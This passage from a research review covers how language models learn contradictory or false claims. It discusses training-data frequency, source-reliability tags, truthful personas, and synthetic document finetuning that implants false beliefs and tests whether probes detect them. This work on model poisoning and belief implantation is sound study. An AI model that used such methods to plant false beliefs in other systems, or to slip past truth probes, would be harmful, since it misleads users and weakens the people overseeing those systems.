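Another experiment varied the length of a single false rule by having it store between 1 and 64 constants. In the 86M-parameter model, the correct solution's share against the one error in the corpus rose from 55.6% to 71.8% as the rule got longer, which the compression account predicts. The correct solution's share against all the errors the rule could produce fell slightly, from 55.6% to 51.3%.

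The current version withdraws the claims that a longer false description strengthens the preference for the truth, that coherent errors fall below chance, and that the preference for correct answers exists at every size. It keeps compression only as a motivation for the experiments. The March abstract's range of 65% to 85% correct is also a pair-accuracy result and overstates the effect. Its figure of 71% for random name changes in Wikipedia text has no clear meaning, because a model with no preference would score close to 100% on that test.

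### How often each answer appears

When a false rule is more common than the true one, the models favour the false one. For coherent errors, Krestnikov varied the proportions of correct and false solutions in the training data of the 3.5M models. With 40% correct and 60% false solutions, the models favoured the false solution in 72% of pairs, rising to 85% at 30/70 and 90% at 20/80. Each problem here has only one false solution, so pair accuracy isn't inflated.

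These percentages are shares of comparisons, not probabilities. A model that reproduced a 40/60 split exactly would give every false solution a probability of 60% and so favour it in every pair. The 72% figure therefore doesn't mean that the models exaggerate the majority view.

Random errors do less damage than their frequency would suggest, even when they outnumber correct solutions. Krestnikov trained 86M-parameter models with two or four different random errors for each correct solution. A model that matched frequencies would give the correct solution a share of 33.3% or 20%, respectively, but the measured shares were 44.9% and 36.1%. If this holds for ordinary text, ten pages that repeat one false date would do more harm than ten pages that each give a different false date.

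A fact's frequency in real pretraining corpora also predicts whether models recall it. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) examined six stages in the training of OLMo, a model whose training text is public. The probability of correct recall was higher by roughly the same amount for each tenfold increase in a fact's mentions. This relationship appeared early in pretraining and grew stronger.

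However, a model can forget a fact that appears often in its training text. *LMEnt* (2025) followed a one-billion-parameter model through pretraining and tested it every 20,000 steps. Between tests, the model forgot some facts whose subject and answer had appeared together more than 1,000 times in that interval, and learned some whose subject and answer had appeared together only one to ten times. These counts cover mentions of the right answer, but Krestnikov's results suggest that for a disputed fact, the number of competing answers and whether they agree with each other also matter.

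### Adding contradictions to a trained model

Pretraining a large model from scratch is expensive, so most researchers continue pretraining an existing model on text with known contradictions. *ConflictBank*, an early example from 2024, mixed passages supporting a fact with passages that conflict with it, in ratios of 1:0, 2:1, 1:1 and 2:3. Each mixture had 1.06 billion tokens. The test used multiple-choice questions that the models had previously answered correctly.

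Even when two-thirds of the text supported the original answers and one-third conflicted with them, the rate of original answers fell by 41.5% for Llama 2 7B and by 37.6% for Mistral 7B. More conflicting text lowered the rate further. If the prompt included a passage that supported the original answer, the models chose that answer regardless of how much conflicting text they had trained on.

Much of the conflicting text in this experiment is compatible with the original facts. Some passages describe a future date, such as one in which Elon Musk is the chief executive of Google in 2035. Others are about a different person with the same name. A model that kept track of dates and namesakes could learn these passages and still give the original answer. The drop may therefore partly reflect a failure to keep track of this context, but the published averages combine all kinds of conflict, so they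 can't show how much.

In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) tested direct contradictions, such as whether the capital of France is Paris or Marseille. They continued pretraining Qwen2.5 models (0.5 to 7 billion parameters) on text about 52 items, in styles ranging from forum posts to academic prose. When 10% of the text was false, the models gave the false answer 5% to 9% of the time. This rose to between 27% and 33% when half of the text was false, and to more than 55% when at least 90% was. Responses that matched neither answer stayed at about 25% to 35%, so false answers mostly replaced correct ones.

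Preferences stayed level over many steps and then flipped abruptly. When the text was entirely false, a visible shift came after only about 100,000 tokens. Preferences shifted more for common, concrete facts than for specialised ones, which is surprising if frequent mention in the original pretraining makes a fact harder to displace. There were only 52 items, so this difference could depend on which facts Churina and colleagues chose.

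### Repetition and order

Repeating a false statement in training can change a model's direct answers much more than its other uses of the fact. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained eight models with up to 48 billion parameters on 1,000 statements per country that gave a false capital, such as Berlin for France. They trained control models on the same number of true statements. In direct comparisons of the true and false capitals, the models trained on false statements favoured the false one in 95.8% to 100% of cases.

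Tian and Rizoiu then used the same models in a guessing game. A program has eight city cards and asks the model seven questions of the form "Is the capital one of these four cities?", then picks the card that best fits the answers. It picked the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than with the control models. The program can correct any single wrong answer, which hides some errors, but the gap also appears in individual answers. On a question that separates the two capitals, the smallest model favoured the false side 42.4% of the time, compared with 26.9% to 28.6% for the controls.

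Total errors increased more than choices of the false capital did. For Gemma 2 9B, accuracy in the game fell by 26.4 points, from 88.1% to 61.7%, while choices of the false capital rose by only 10.3 points. If some of a model's answers fit Paris and others fit Berlin, the program may pick a city that neither group of statements named as the capital. Later training on true statements restored the direct answers but not the decisions in the game.

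The effect of repeating a claim also depends on whether the wording varies. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) compared training on one repeated statement with training on varied questions and paraphrases of the same fact. Models trained on the repeated statement recalled the fact well but did worse on questions that required them to apply it or combine it with other facts, and more repetition did not consistently help. Copying one sentence many times is therefore a poor way to simulate a claim that many people state in their own words.

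When a model is trained on claims one after another, it may forget earlier ones or learn later ones only briefly. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) reports training a one-billion-parameter Llama model on the same documents 100 times. The model's prediction of the text improved and then levelled off, but its recall of the facts peaked after three to five passes and then collapsed. Better prediction of a text therefore doesn't guarantee that a model can still recall its claims when answering questions.

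Models also retain traces of when they were trained on something. *Fresh in memory* (2025) finetuned a model on six datasets in sequence and found a direction in its hidden states that runs from material it was never trained on to material it was trained on recently. Training again on an early dataset moved that dataset towards the recent end. A model could in principle use such a trace to favour the newer of two claims. But the order of training matches the order of writing only if developers supply the text by date, and they usually shuffle pretraining text.

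### From experiments to production models

Equal numbers of right and wrong answers are probably rare outside experiments. *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (2025) estimates that about 3.3% of the facts in English Wikipedia contradict another statement there. Wikipedia's editors try to remove contradictions, so the figure for the whole web may be higher. The Wikipedia estimate doesn't measure the ratio of right to wrong answers for any particular disputed fact, which is what Krestnikov varied.

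Krestnikov makes no claims about production models. The study has a single author, though its code and corpora are public. Its main evidence comes from models far smaller than current commercial ones, and its clearest result, 59% at 86M parameters, is a modest effect on generated mathematics problems.

Mathematics may also be a favourable case for the truth. Correct solutions follow shared rules, such as those of multiplication, so each one is supported by thousands of others. No such rule gives a person's birthplace, so a true birthplace may be no more predictable than a false one. Krestnikov could not test this properly on Wikipedia text because even an 86M model trained only on true paragraphs gave the correct name 5.6% of the probability shared between it and about 2,800 possible replacements.

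Experiments with continued pretraining use larger models but present the claims in a less realistic order. The model has usually learned the right answer before a short period of training on narrow text contradicts it, whereas in ordinary pretraining both claims appear among a great deal of unrelated writing. Narrow training also harms general performance even when the text is true. Tian and Rizoiu found that a nine-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model lost 4.39 points on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, after training on false capitals, and 4.08 points after training on true ones. Without the second result, the whole loss could easily be attributed to the false claims.

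Krestnikov's problems also have no authors, dates or differences in style that could show which solution to expect. On the web, errors often cluster on particular sites or in particular kinds of writing, so a production model may be able to tell apart claims that would be equally well supported in these experiments.

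## Learning who is speaking and which sources are reliable

Most text on the web carries signs of its source, such as a site name or writing style. Andreas's account of agent models predicts that a model will use these signs when it answers. The model could also use them during training, by learning claims more fully from sources that have usually been right. In real text, a source's reliability is correlated with its topics and style, so most researchers who test these ideas write their own corpora.

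### Tags that mark reliable and unreliable definitions

Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, tested whether how reliable a source has been affects how a model later learns from it. They finetuned Pythia-2.8B, an openly available model, on two kinds of short document about 4,000 famous people, most of whom were given a random string as an alias. A definition links an alias to a name, as in "qwerty xyz Cleopatra", where "xyz" is the alias and "qwerty" is a tag that stands for the source. A question document asks about the alias and gives the answer, as in "Q: What did xyz do? A: Queen". Definitions and questions never appear in the same document, so the model can connect them only through its weights.

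Training has two stages:

1. The model trains on definitions and questions. For aliases with the reliable tag, the answers always fit the person named in the definition. For aliases with the unreliable tag they never do. A definition may link "abc" to Socrates, for example, but all the answers about abc are wrong for Socrates.
2. The model trains only on definitions, which give new aliases to new people. Some carry the reliable tag and some the unreliable one.

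The researchers then asked questions about the new aliases. Every definition in the second stage fits the answers scored as correct, so only the tags could make the model use some definitions more than others. The tags are meaningless strings that changed in each of the 20 runs, so pretraining cannot explain a preference for one of them.

After the second stage, the model correctly answered more of the questions about aliases whose definitions had the reliable tag than about those whose definitions had the other tag. Krasheninnikov and colleagues describe the differences as "small but significant". They call the effect implicit meta-learning, because ordinary training on one set of text changed how the model learned from the next. During training, the model predicted the text of both kinds of definition equally well, but it used the content of the reliably tagged ones more when answering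 questions.

As a baseline, the first stage included aliases with questions but no definition. Reliable definitions raised accuracy above this baseline, and unreliable ones lowered it slightly. The model therefore didn't ignore the unreliable definitions, although using them could only hurt its predictions of the training answers.

Some definitions in the second stage carried a third tag that the model had never encountered. When the model was asked directly for the name behind an alias, the gap in accuracy between the reliable and unreliable tags was wider than on biographical questions, but the model was more accurate with the unknown tag than with either of them. Krasheninnikov and colleagues are unsure why. In a variant that combined both stages into one, the model did best with the reliable tag. The two-stage result shows that the model treats the two familiar tags differently, but it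 is weak evidence that the model learned to favour the reliable one over an unknown source.

The effect became noticeable at about one billion parameters and was stronger in larger models. It also appeared in models from other families, in a small transformer trained from scratch on lists of numbers, and in an image classifier, so it doesn't require pretraining or natural language. Word order affected the result. On the direct question about names, the effect appeared only when the person's name came last in the definition, and it vanished when the tag followed the name.

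The way training adjusts the weights may be part of the explanation. Krasheninnikov and colleagues took a model after the first stage and calculated how each new definition would change its weights. When a definition had the reliable tag, this change was closer in direction to the change that the matching questions would cause, so learning the definition would also push the model towards the right answers. The cause of this alignment is still unclear.

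The model might instead store the tag with each claim and use it when answering. The researchers tested for this by training probes on the hidden states for test questions. With the standard word order, the probes could not identify which tag an alias's definition had carried. This failure isn't conclusive, but it suggests that a source's reputation can affect how strongly a model learns a claim without the model storing where the claim came from.

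### Truthful and untruthful personas

Web pages rarely carry a tag showing how reliable their author is. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) propose in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* that models infer this from the text itself. Authors who tend to be right may share features such as a formal style or agreement on certain facts. A model could learn to group these authors into a truthful persona, then answer according to whether the prompt resembles that persona's writing. Without this grouping, the model would treat one author's accuracy about vaccines as unrelated to another's accuracy about economics.

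If this is correct, then before the model answers, its hidden states should show which persona it has inferred. Joshi and colleagues tested this on Alpaca, a chat model from 2023, with TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. They trained probes to predict, from the hidden states for the question alone, whether the model's answer would be truthful. The best probe's F1 score, which accounts for both false alarms and missed cases, was about 65%, better than guessing. The score rose as the probe received later tokens of the question.

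Topic doesn't fully explain the probe's accuracy, because the probe beat guessing in five of the six largest question categories. But Joshi and colleagues note that the probe may be detecting false assumptions in the question. It might also be detecting how difficult the question is for Alpaca, and neither of these is a representation of an author.

They also finetuned Alpaca on truthful answers to some TruthfulQA questions and tested it on others about unrelated facts. These are the percentages of truthful answers:

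| Finetuning data | TruthfulQA, automatic judge | TruthfulQA, human judges | BigBench misconceptions, human judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.0% | 31.7% | 54.2% |
| Truthful answers | 74.4% | 58.0% | 59.4% |
| Untruthful answers | 9.8% | 6.7% | 30.7% |
| TriviaQA (ordinary trivia) | 24.4% | 15.2% | 45.3% |
| MS MARCO (search questions) | 37.8% | 21.3% | 49.2% |

The last two rows show that practice at answering questions doesn't explain the gain. But on BigBench, a separate dataset, the gain shrinks to 5.2 points, well within the margin of error of about 10 points. Joshi and colleagues note that "no" is often the right answer in TruthfulQA, so the model may have partly learned to reject the premise of a question. Only the decline after untruthful finetuning is clear on both datasets.

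These experiments can't show whether the persona comes from the structure of the pretraining text, so Joshi and colleagues built a corpus in which they could remove that structure. Each line names an agent and gives an equation. The researchers label one interpretation of each operator true and another false. For example, an operator might mean addition under the true interpretation and subtraction under the false one, so applying it to 3 and 2 would give 5 or 1.

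In the version with a truthful persona, agents A and B use the true interpretation of every operator at least 80% of the time, and C and D do so at most 20% of the time. In the version without one, each agent is truthful about a different set of operators. The corpus still contains true equations for every operator, but no group of agents is truthful about all of them.

Joshi and colleagues trained small transformers on both versions and probed them just before the answer, testing the probe on operators it had not been trained on. The probe predicted truthful answers better and more consistently when the corpus had a truthful persona.

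They also trained models on agents that used only three of four operators. When the corpus had a truthful persona, the model extended an agent's truthfulness on those three operators to the fourth. Without a truthful persona in the corpus, the model answered falsely for the same agent on the fourth operator, because the most similar agent in the training data was wrong about it.

Just before the model answered, another set of probes could recover the true answer with 92% to 100% accuracy and the false one with 79% to 96%, whichever kind of agent the line named. Control probes for the answers to an unrelated operation reached about 46% and 25%. The network apparently computes both answers and selects the one that fits the agent. This is direct evidence, at least in a small model, that the same weights can store incompatible claims, with the source determining which one the model outputs.

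The experiment provides less evidence about truth, because nothing in the arithmetic makes addition truer than subtraction for an invented operator. Swapping the researchers' labels would leave the probe's task essentially unchanged. The model learned which agents agree with one another. The agents also have explicit names, which are a much easier cue than the style of a web page.

### True statements that appear together

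A model may be able to group statements by reliability even without names or differences in style. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) starts from the truth co-occurrence hypothesis, which is that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. If a page describes the moon landing as a hoax, it is more likely to contain another falsehood, and a model that recognises the first can better predict the second.

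To check this on real text, they used *MAVEN-FACT* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2024), a dataset that labels events mentioned in articles by whether they happened. Of the 71,274 events labeled as certain in its training portion, 2.09% are "certain-false". If the labels were independent, two events would both be certain-false with probability 0.00044, but for two events in the same article the probability is 0.0009, about twice as high.

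This is weak evidence for the hypothesis, because the labels don't mark false claims. Li and colleagues asked annotators to judge from the text alone, so a certain-false event is one that the article presents as not having happened, such as an attack that the police prevented. An article that reports a prevented attack may be accurate. The check shows that mentions of things that didn't happen cluster in certain articles. Ravfogel and colleagues describe the texts as news articles, but the texts come from *MAVEN* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2020), a set of 4,480 Wikipedia documents.

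The association is also small. If one event in an article is certain-false, the probability that another is too rises from about 2% to about 4%. By the same figures, knowing one event's label reduces uncertainty about another's by only about 0.0003 bits.

Each sequence in the toy corpus has four tokens, a subject and an attribute followed by another subject and attribute, such as "France's capital", "Paris", "Churchill's nationality", "British". Both attributes are correct in a share ρ of the sequences and random in the rest. A model can therefore use the first pair to predict, almost with certainty, whether the second attribute will be correct.

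The benefit of using this information can be calculated. Suppose that ρ is 0.8 and a model has memorised every correct attribute but ignores the first pair. Its best policy is to give the correct attribute a probability of about 0.8 and spread the other 0.2 over the alternatives. In true sequences, this costs −log₂ 0.8, or 0.32 bits, compared with a model that knows the sequence is true. In false sequences, it costs −log₂ 0.2, or 2.32 bits more than necessary. The average cost is

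0.8 × 0.32 + 0.2 × 2.32 ≈ 0.72 bits

With a very large number of possible attributes, the general formula is the binary entropy of ρ:

H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂ (1 − ρ)

The saving is largest, at 1 bit, when half of the sequences are true. When 99% are true (ρ = 0.99), it is only 0.08 bits, because a model that always predicts the true version is rarely wrong. Training still pushes the model to separate true from false sequences, but much more weakly.

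Ravfogel and colleagues found that a one-layer transformer learned to separate true from false sequences even at ρ = 0.99, in two phases. Within 1,000 batches, it had memorised the correct attributes and gave them nearly all the probability, whether the first pair was true or false. A probe could not tell true from false sequences until about 7,500 batches, or roughly a million sequences, when the separation appeared abruptly. At about the same time, the model began to give the memorised attribute less probability after a false pair. This order makes sense because a model can't detect a mismatch until it has memorised something to compare the text with.

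The separation still emerged at ρ = 0.999, where the saving is about 0.01 bits, but it emerged later. It did not emerge in these models when every sequence was true. Small transformers trained on pairs of ordinary English sentences about real people and places went through the same two phases.

### How layer normalisation separates true from false

Layer normalisation is a standard operation that rescales each hidden state to a fixed length. Ravfogel and colleagues use a simplified model to show how this rescaling can turn a mismatch into a signal that a linear probe can detect.

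In this model, the subject "France's capital" adds a component for its memorised attribute, Paris, and subtracts one for itself. The attribute "Paris" adds a component for France's capital and subtracts one for Paris. If the two appear together, these contributions cancel, completely if they are equally strong. If "Rome" replaces "Paris", they don't cancel, and the resulting vector is longer.

Before normalisation, no linear boundary can separate the true pairs from the false ones. The vectors for France–Paris and Italy–Rome have the same sum as those for France–Rome and Italy–Paris, so a linear score can't place both true pairs above a threshold and both false pairs below it.

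Normalisation divides each vector by its length, so the fixed component that marks a vector's position in the sequence shrinks more in longer vectors. If all the learned contributions have a strength of 1, a true pair's vector has length √2 and a false pair's has length √3. After normalisation, the position component is about 0.71 for true pairs and 0.58 for false ones, so a threshold between those values separates them. The same rescaling makes the model more confident in the memorised attribute after a true pair.

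Large models may not use this mechanism. Ravfogel and colleagues examined training checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B and found no evidence that normalisation creates the separation in that model. The separation emerged gradually over many layers. The two phases also overlapped. Between steps 3,000 and 80,000, the share of facts that the model completed correctly rose from 24% to 82%, while the probe's score rose from 0.59 to 0.80, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

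They tested the hypothesis itself on Llama-3-8B, using statements about the languages people speak. After two false statements, the probability of the correct language in the next statement was 4.55 times lower than after two true ones. Shifting the model's hidden states along a truth direction tended to raise that probability again.

The hypothesis predicts this drop, but there is another possible cause. Models readily pick up patterns from examples in a prompt, so a model might continue a pattern of two wrong answers even if falsehoods didn't cluster in its pretraining text.

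### Source labels in pretraining

Developers can write the source at the top of each training document so that the model doesn't have to infer it. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, put the site's address, such as en.wikipedia.org, before each document for the first 90% of pretraining. They left it out for the last 10% so that the model would also work without it.

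A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained this way on 160 billion tokens averaged 56.7% on ten benchmarks. A standard model averaged 55.7% with the same amount of text and needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7%. But the labels did not improve the model's prediction of unlabelled text, and each result comes from a single training run.

Putting a site's address in the prompt also affects the model's answers. With no address, the model scored 54.7% on a test of common-sense questions. It scored 60.9% with the address of factmonster.com, a trivia site, and 53.6% with that of 4chan, a message board known for offensive content. The model has evidently linked each site's name to a kind of text, and this link can make its answers better or worse.

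Gao and colleagues also tried scrambled addresses, which still identify a site but have no readable name. They concluded that labels help mainly by grouping documents from the same source. Later experiments suggest that how detailed a label is also matters. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) found that training with addresses on 60 billion tokens matched training without them on 100 billion, while topic labels and quality scores made no noticeable difference to training speed. *Beyond URLs* (2025) achieved the same speedup with more detailed quality scores, but combining them with addresses brought no further gain.

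Developers have since used the method in a large open model. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes placing a readable header before each pretraining document that lists the document's content type, language, domain and source. At first, the model also learned to predict the header. The developers later removed the header from the training loss because they hypothesized that the model had already learned to use it.

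Labels can also weaken a model's ability to infer the source when they are missing. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, generated sequences from 32 artificial grammars. Five binary choices define each grammar, and the labels revealed none, some or all of these choices in half of the training sequences. Higuchi and colleagues then gave the models the start of an unlabelled sequence and measured how often they completed it grammatically:

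| Choices revealed by labels | 5-token prompt | 10-token prompt | 25-token prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.0% | 83.4% | 81.6% |
| One | 80.2% | 82.0% | 88.4% |
| Three | 7.2% | 88.4% | 87.8% |
| All five | 0.0% | 74.0% | 83.0% |

Models trained with detailed labels failed almost completely on the shortest prompts. Probes of their hidden states identified the grammar about as well as chance, while probes of the model trained without labels did better. The gap largely closed once prompts reached 50 tokens. A model that often receives the source as a label apparently learns less about recognising it from a few words. This matters for disputed claims because users often ask about them in one short question.

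None of these labelling experiments measured what a model does when labelled sources contradict each other. Grouping text by source raised benchmark scores, but a model could benefit from the grouping without storing each site's claims separately.

### When a reliable-sounding source is wrong

In Ravfogel and colleagues' toy corpus, the "true" attribute is the one that appears most often with a subject. The false attributes are random, like Krestnikov's random errors, so no single false attribute appears as often as the true one. Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that false versions of real facts are not uniformly random.

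Suppose that 70% of the pages on some subject repeat the same mistake. If a network worked like the toy model, it would memorise the mistake. When a page gave the correct answer, the network would register a mismatch and become less confident that the page's next claim would match what it had memorised. It would therefore treat pages that correct the mistake as unreliable and pages that repeat it as reliable.

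Krasheninnikov and colleagues came close to testing this in a variation of their first stage with imperfect tags. Some definitions with the reliable tag conflicted with the questions, and some with the unreliable tag agreed with them. When the tags were right half the time, the model ignored them and absorbed definitions according to whether they agreed with the questions.

When the tags were right 95% of the time, the model absorbed false definitions with the reliable tag more fully than correct definitions with the unreliable tag. This happened even though the training text included five questions about each alias, and for the false definitions all five answers contradicted the name given. A model can therefore learn an error from a usually reliable source despite direct evidence against it, at least in this small artificial setting.

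Relying on a source that is right 95% of the time is sensible when there is no other evidence. The model failed here by giving too little weight to the other evidence it had.

On the web, a model must also recognise reliability from surface features, which anyone can copy. Gao and colleagues wrote a web address to suit each of their ten benchmarks, but the sites did not have to exist. For one science test, they made up factquizmaster.com. These addresses raised the average score of the model trained with labels from 56.7% to 57.2%. The gain is small, but it suggests that a name can help even when the source has no track record. Joshi and colleagues leave open whether their truthful persona reflects actual truth or only superficial features of truthful writing.

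A mistake in a respected encyclopedia has the same style and web address as the correct claims around it, so these cues would not reveal the error. Widespread errors are even harder to detect because other texts support them. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that conspiracy theories and common misunderstandings could affect models in this way, because they are prevalent enough to seem consistent with the rest of the training data.

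## Finetuning on false claims, with and without warnings

Tian and Rizoiu's experiment with false capitals showed that a model may repeat a claim without reasoning from it. To try to teach a claim more thoroughly, researchers use synthetic document finetuning, in which they finetune a model on thousands of machine-generated documents, all written as if the claim were true. Because they control the documents, they can also add a warning that the claim is false and check whether the model learns the warning too.

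### How synthetic document finetuning works

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, used this method to test how deeply models take in false claims. The method has four steps:

1. Describe, in several paragraphs, a world in which the claim is true, with background, supporting evidence and consequences.
2. Have a language model list suitable types of document, such as news articles and textbooks, then propose ideas for each type, write the documents and revise them.
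3. Put the same short marker at the start of every document, and add an equal number of ordinary web pages.
4. Finetune a chat model to predict all of this text, as in pretraining, but without scoring it on the marker.

For each claim, Slocum and colleagues used 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, or 20 million tokens in total. They trained only a LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights, and left the model's original weights fixed. They included the marker and the web pages because models trained without them tended to bring up the claim in unrelated conversations.

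They taught 24 false claims, one at a time, to Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available chat model. The claims fall into four grades of plausibility:

| Grade | Claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity weakens with the cube of distance |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| False version of an event before the model's knowledge cutoff | 5 | Kansas voters removed abortion protections from the state constitution in 2022 |
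| False version of an event after the cutoff | 5 | The United States abandoned its April 2025 tariff plan within days |

A model has no training text from after its knowledge cutoff, so claims in the last grade contradict nothing it has learned. Claims in the other grades contradict its pretraining, but the new documents all agree with one another. The design shows whether a large set of consistent documents can displace an older claim, but not what happens when a model learns both sides of a dispute together.

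Slocum and colleagues compared finetuning with prompting and direct weight editing. For prompting, a language model wrote 20 persuasive prompts for each claim, and the researchers used the most effective one. For weight editing, they used AlphaEdit, which changes the weights of one layer so that a given subject leads to a new answer. AlphaEdit works on short associations, such as the one between France and Paris, so they had to break each description into single-sentence edits. This mismatch may partly explain AlphaEdit's poor results.

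### Using a claim and defending it

Slocum and colleagues first tested generality, meaning whether a model uses the claim when a question doesn't mention it. For the egregious claim that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, they asked for code to control a smart oven, safety rules for commercial bakeries, and an estimate of what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment. Another language model judged whether each answer fitted the false claim or the true one, and the researchers left out ambiguous answers.

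Prompted and finetuned models both used most of the false claims in these tests, although they used the egregious ones less in practical tasks. Edited models mostly failed to use the claims. The finetuned models also gave the false answers equally often in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean, although all the documents were in English. Training on paraphrases of a single description worked about as well as training on varied documents for direct questions, but much less well for indirect ones.

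The second property was robustness to challenge. In one test, the prompt told the model that it had just been "finetuned on something false" and asked it to answer from common sense and first principles. In another, the model had to find the errors in a text that contained the false claim. In a third, another language model argued against the claim over four turns of conversation.

Prompted models often stopped asserting the false claims under pressure. When told to answer from first principles, a prompted model correctly stated that Kansas voters had rejected the amendment, while the finetuned model still answered that the amendment had passed by 52% to 48%. Finetuned models kept asserting most claims under all three kinds of pressure, but did so less consistently for the egregious ones.

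The false law of gravity shows this inconsistency. Doubling the distance between two objects divides the force between them by four under the true law and by eight under the false one. The finetuned model used the false law to solve physics problems and even to estimate the chance of finding planets around other stars. But when the researchers asked it to criticise a text containing the false law, it identified the law as wrong. The true law was evidently still available in the weights, and the type of request affected which law the model used.

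Two further tests make it less likely that finetuned models are only pretending. Slocum and colleagues put models in situations where a false answer would cause harm. For subtle claims and claims about events before the knowledge cutoff, models told to pretend a claim was true stopped asserting it much more often than finetuned models did. They also had a finetuned reasoning model, Qwen3-32B, write up to about 1,200 tokens of critical reasoning before answering. More reasoning did not consistently reduce the false answers, and the model switched positions partway through in at most 10% of cases. This may be because it was not trained to question what it had learned.

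Outside evidence had more effect. Finetuned models gave the false answer much less often when a simulated web search returned the true account. But a search result with the false account moved the original model about as far toward the false answer, so models appear to follow search results whether or not they are correct.

### Whether hidden states distinguish the false claims

Slocum and colleagues also tested whether the hidden states for an implanted claim resemble those for real knowledge. They trained a standard truth probe on 200 true and false statements about unrelated subjects, such as whether a name refers to a company or an artist. They applied it to pairs of answers, one matching the false claim and the other the fact it replaced. An implanted claim passed only if the probe classified the false answer as true and the true answer as false.

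Most claims passed the probe test with both prompting and finetuning, except the most egregious ones. Prompted models had abandoned many of the same claims under pressure, so passing is weak evidence of a lasting belief. The probe may partly detect which answer the model is about to support in the current conversation.

The adversarial probe is a stricter test that looks for any single direction in the hidden states that separates implanted falsehoods from truths. The researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and also used 20 facts they had not implanted. They trained the probe on 59 of these 60 facts and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each fact. The implanted true facts keep the probe from succeeding merely by recognising content from synthetic documents.

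This probe detected most of the false claims. With finetuning, it failed on all the events after the model's cutoff and on three of the five before it. The failures on the later events are unsurprising, because the model had no earlier information that could show the claims were false. The failures on the three earlier events are more informative, because text about what really happened was available before the cutoff. When the researchers left the implanted true facts out of the probe's training, it detected false claims about more of the earlier events, but still not all of them.

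The probe may detect claims that the model does not reject. Slocum and colleagues broke the probe's direction into more interpretable components. Some responded to false statements, some to hypothetical scenarios, and others to words for what is normal or conventional. The synthetic documents used words expressing surprise far more often than ordinary web pages did, so the probe may partly have detected the word choices of the program that generated them.

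### How much text, and from whom

The number of documents needed depends on how implausible the claim is. Models typically began to give the false answer after training on between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or about one to five million tokens. By 10,000 documents, they gave it at a high rate when asked directly about the subtle claims and the events before the cutoff. For egregious claims, the rate kept rising with more documents. One such claim is that programmers widely use an "ignore below" comment to make reviewers skip code. Models gave false answers about it 80% of the time after training on 40,000 different documents, but only 50% of the time after the same amount of training on 2,000 repeated documents.

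A claim's plausibility can be measured before finetuning, from the probability the original model gives the false option in a multiple-choice question. This probability accounted for nearly 60% of the variation between claims on most tests.

The apparent credibility of the sources had little effect when Slocum and colleagues rewrote the documents to cite well-known people and institutions, invented ones, or none at all. Replacing technical language with everyday language lowered belief somewhat, but it also made the documents more generic. The documents worked best when they agreed with the underlying description and stated the claim clearly.

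This seems to conflict with Krasheninnikov and colleagues' finding that a source's past reliability affects how a model learns from it. But their model had just trained on examples that showed which tag was reliable. Nothing in these documents showed that one institution was right more often than another. To treat the institutions differently, Llama would have had to apply what it had learned about them in pretraining, and there is little sign that it did.

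### Documents marked as false

In another experiment, Slocum and colleagues put a warning at the top of every training document. One version stated that the document was synthetic and was meant to make models believe something false. A longer version summarised the false account and identified which parts were untrue. A third described the text as a fake document from "Makebelievistan".

The warnings reduced belief in egregious claims but had little or no effect on belief in more plausible ones. The model could interpret the warnings, because when the researchers showed it a document and asked whether the document was trustworthy, it easily identified it as false. Training on the same document still moved the model's later answers towards the claim.

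Training on conversations instead of documents did prevent this when each conversation began with an instruction that listed the false facts and told the model to pretend they were true. Once the researchers removed the instruction, the model no longer gave the false answers. A similar instruction at the top of ordinary documents blocked the egregious claims but only weakened the others.

In informal experiments described on a web forum, attributing a document to a known fiction author reduced a model's belief in the document's claims more than a plain denial did. The experimenter later said this result was largely due to differences in wording.

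### Does a model learn the label "fictional"?

In *Epistemic Goggles*, Penman (2026) ran his own tests of marked documents on Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model. One set of documents claims that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics. Another describes an invented dentist in Portland. Two more sets cover 24 invented novelists and 50 invented subjects from different fields. In the annotated version, text before and after each document states that its content is fictional.

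After training, Penman asked the models about the claims without showing them the documents, and counted the answers that treated the claims as false. Overall, models trained on annotated documents treated the claims as false in about 9% of answers, compared with about 91% for models trained on unannotated documents with his own method, Goggles.

Goggles changes the gradient, the set of adjustments that training makes to the weights after processing some text. While the model trains on a document, a small added network receives the adapter's inputs, outputs and gradients, and adds a correction to the adjustments. Penman trained this network in advance:

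1. He gave the original model a prompt with a claim, the correct fact, and a statement that the claim was fictional. He recorded how it answered questions about the claim.
2. He finetuned a fresh adapter on documents containing the claim, with the added network correcting the gradients.
3. He asked the finetuned model the same questions without the statement, and adjusted the added network to bring the answers closer to the recorded ones.
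4. He repeated this over many subjects, and also adjusted the network to keep the model's answers to unrelated questions unchanged.

After that, the network stayed fixed and Penman applied it to subjects it had not been trained on. He made one version for "fictional" and another that attributes the documents to a safety test by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. These are the percentages of answers that treated the claims as false:

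| Training | Sheeran | Dentist | Novelists | Mixed subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents without annotations | 22% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
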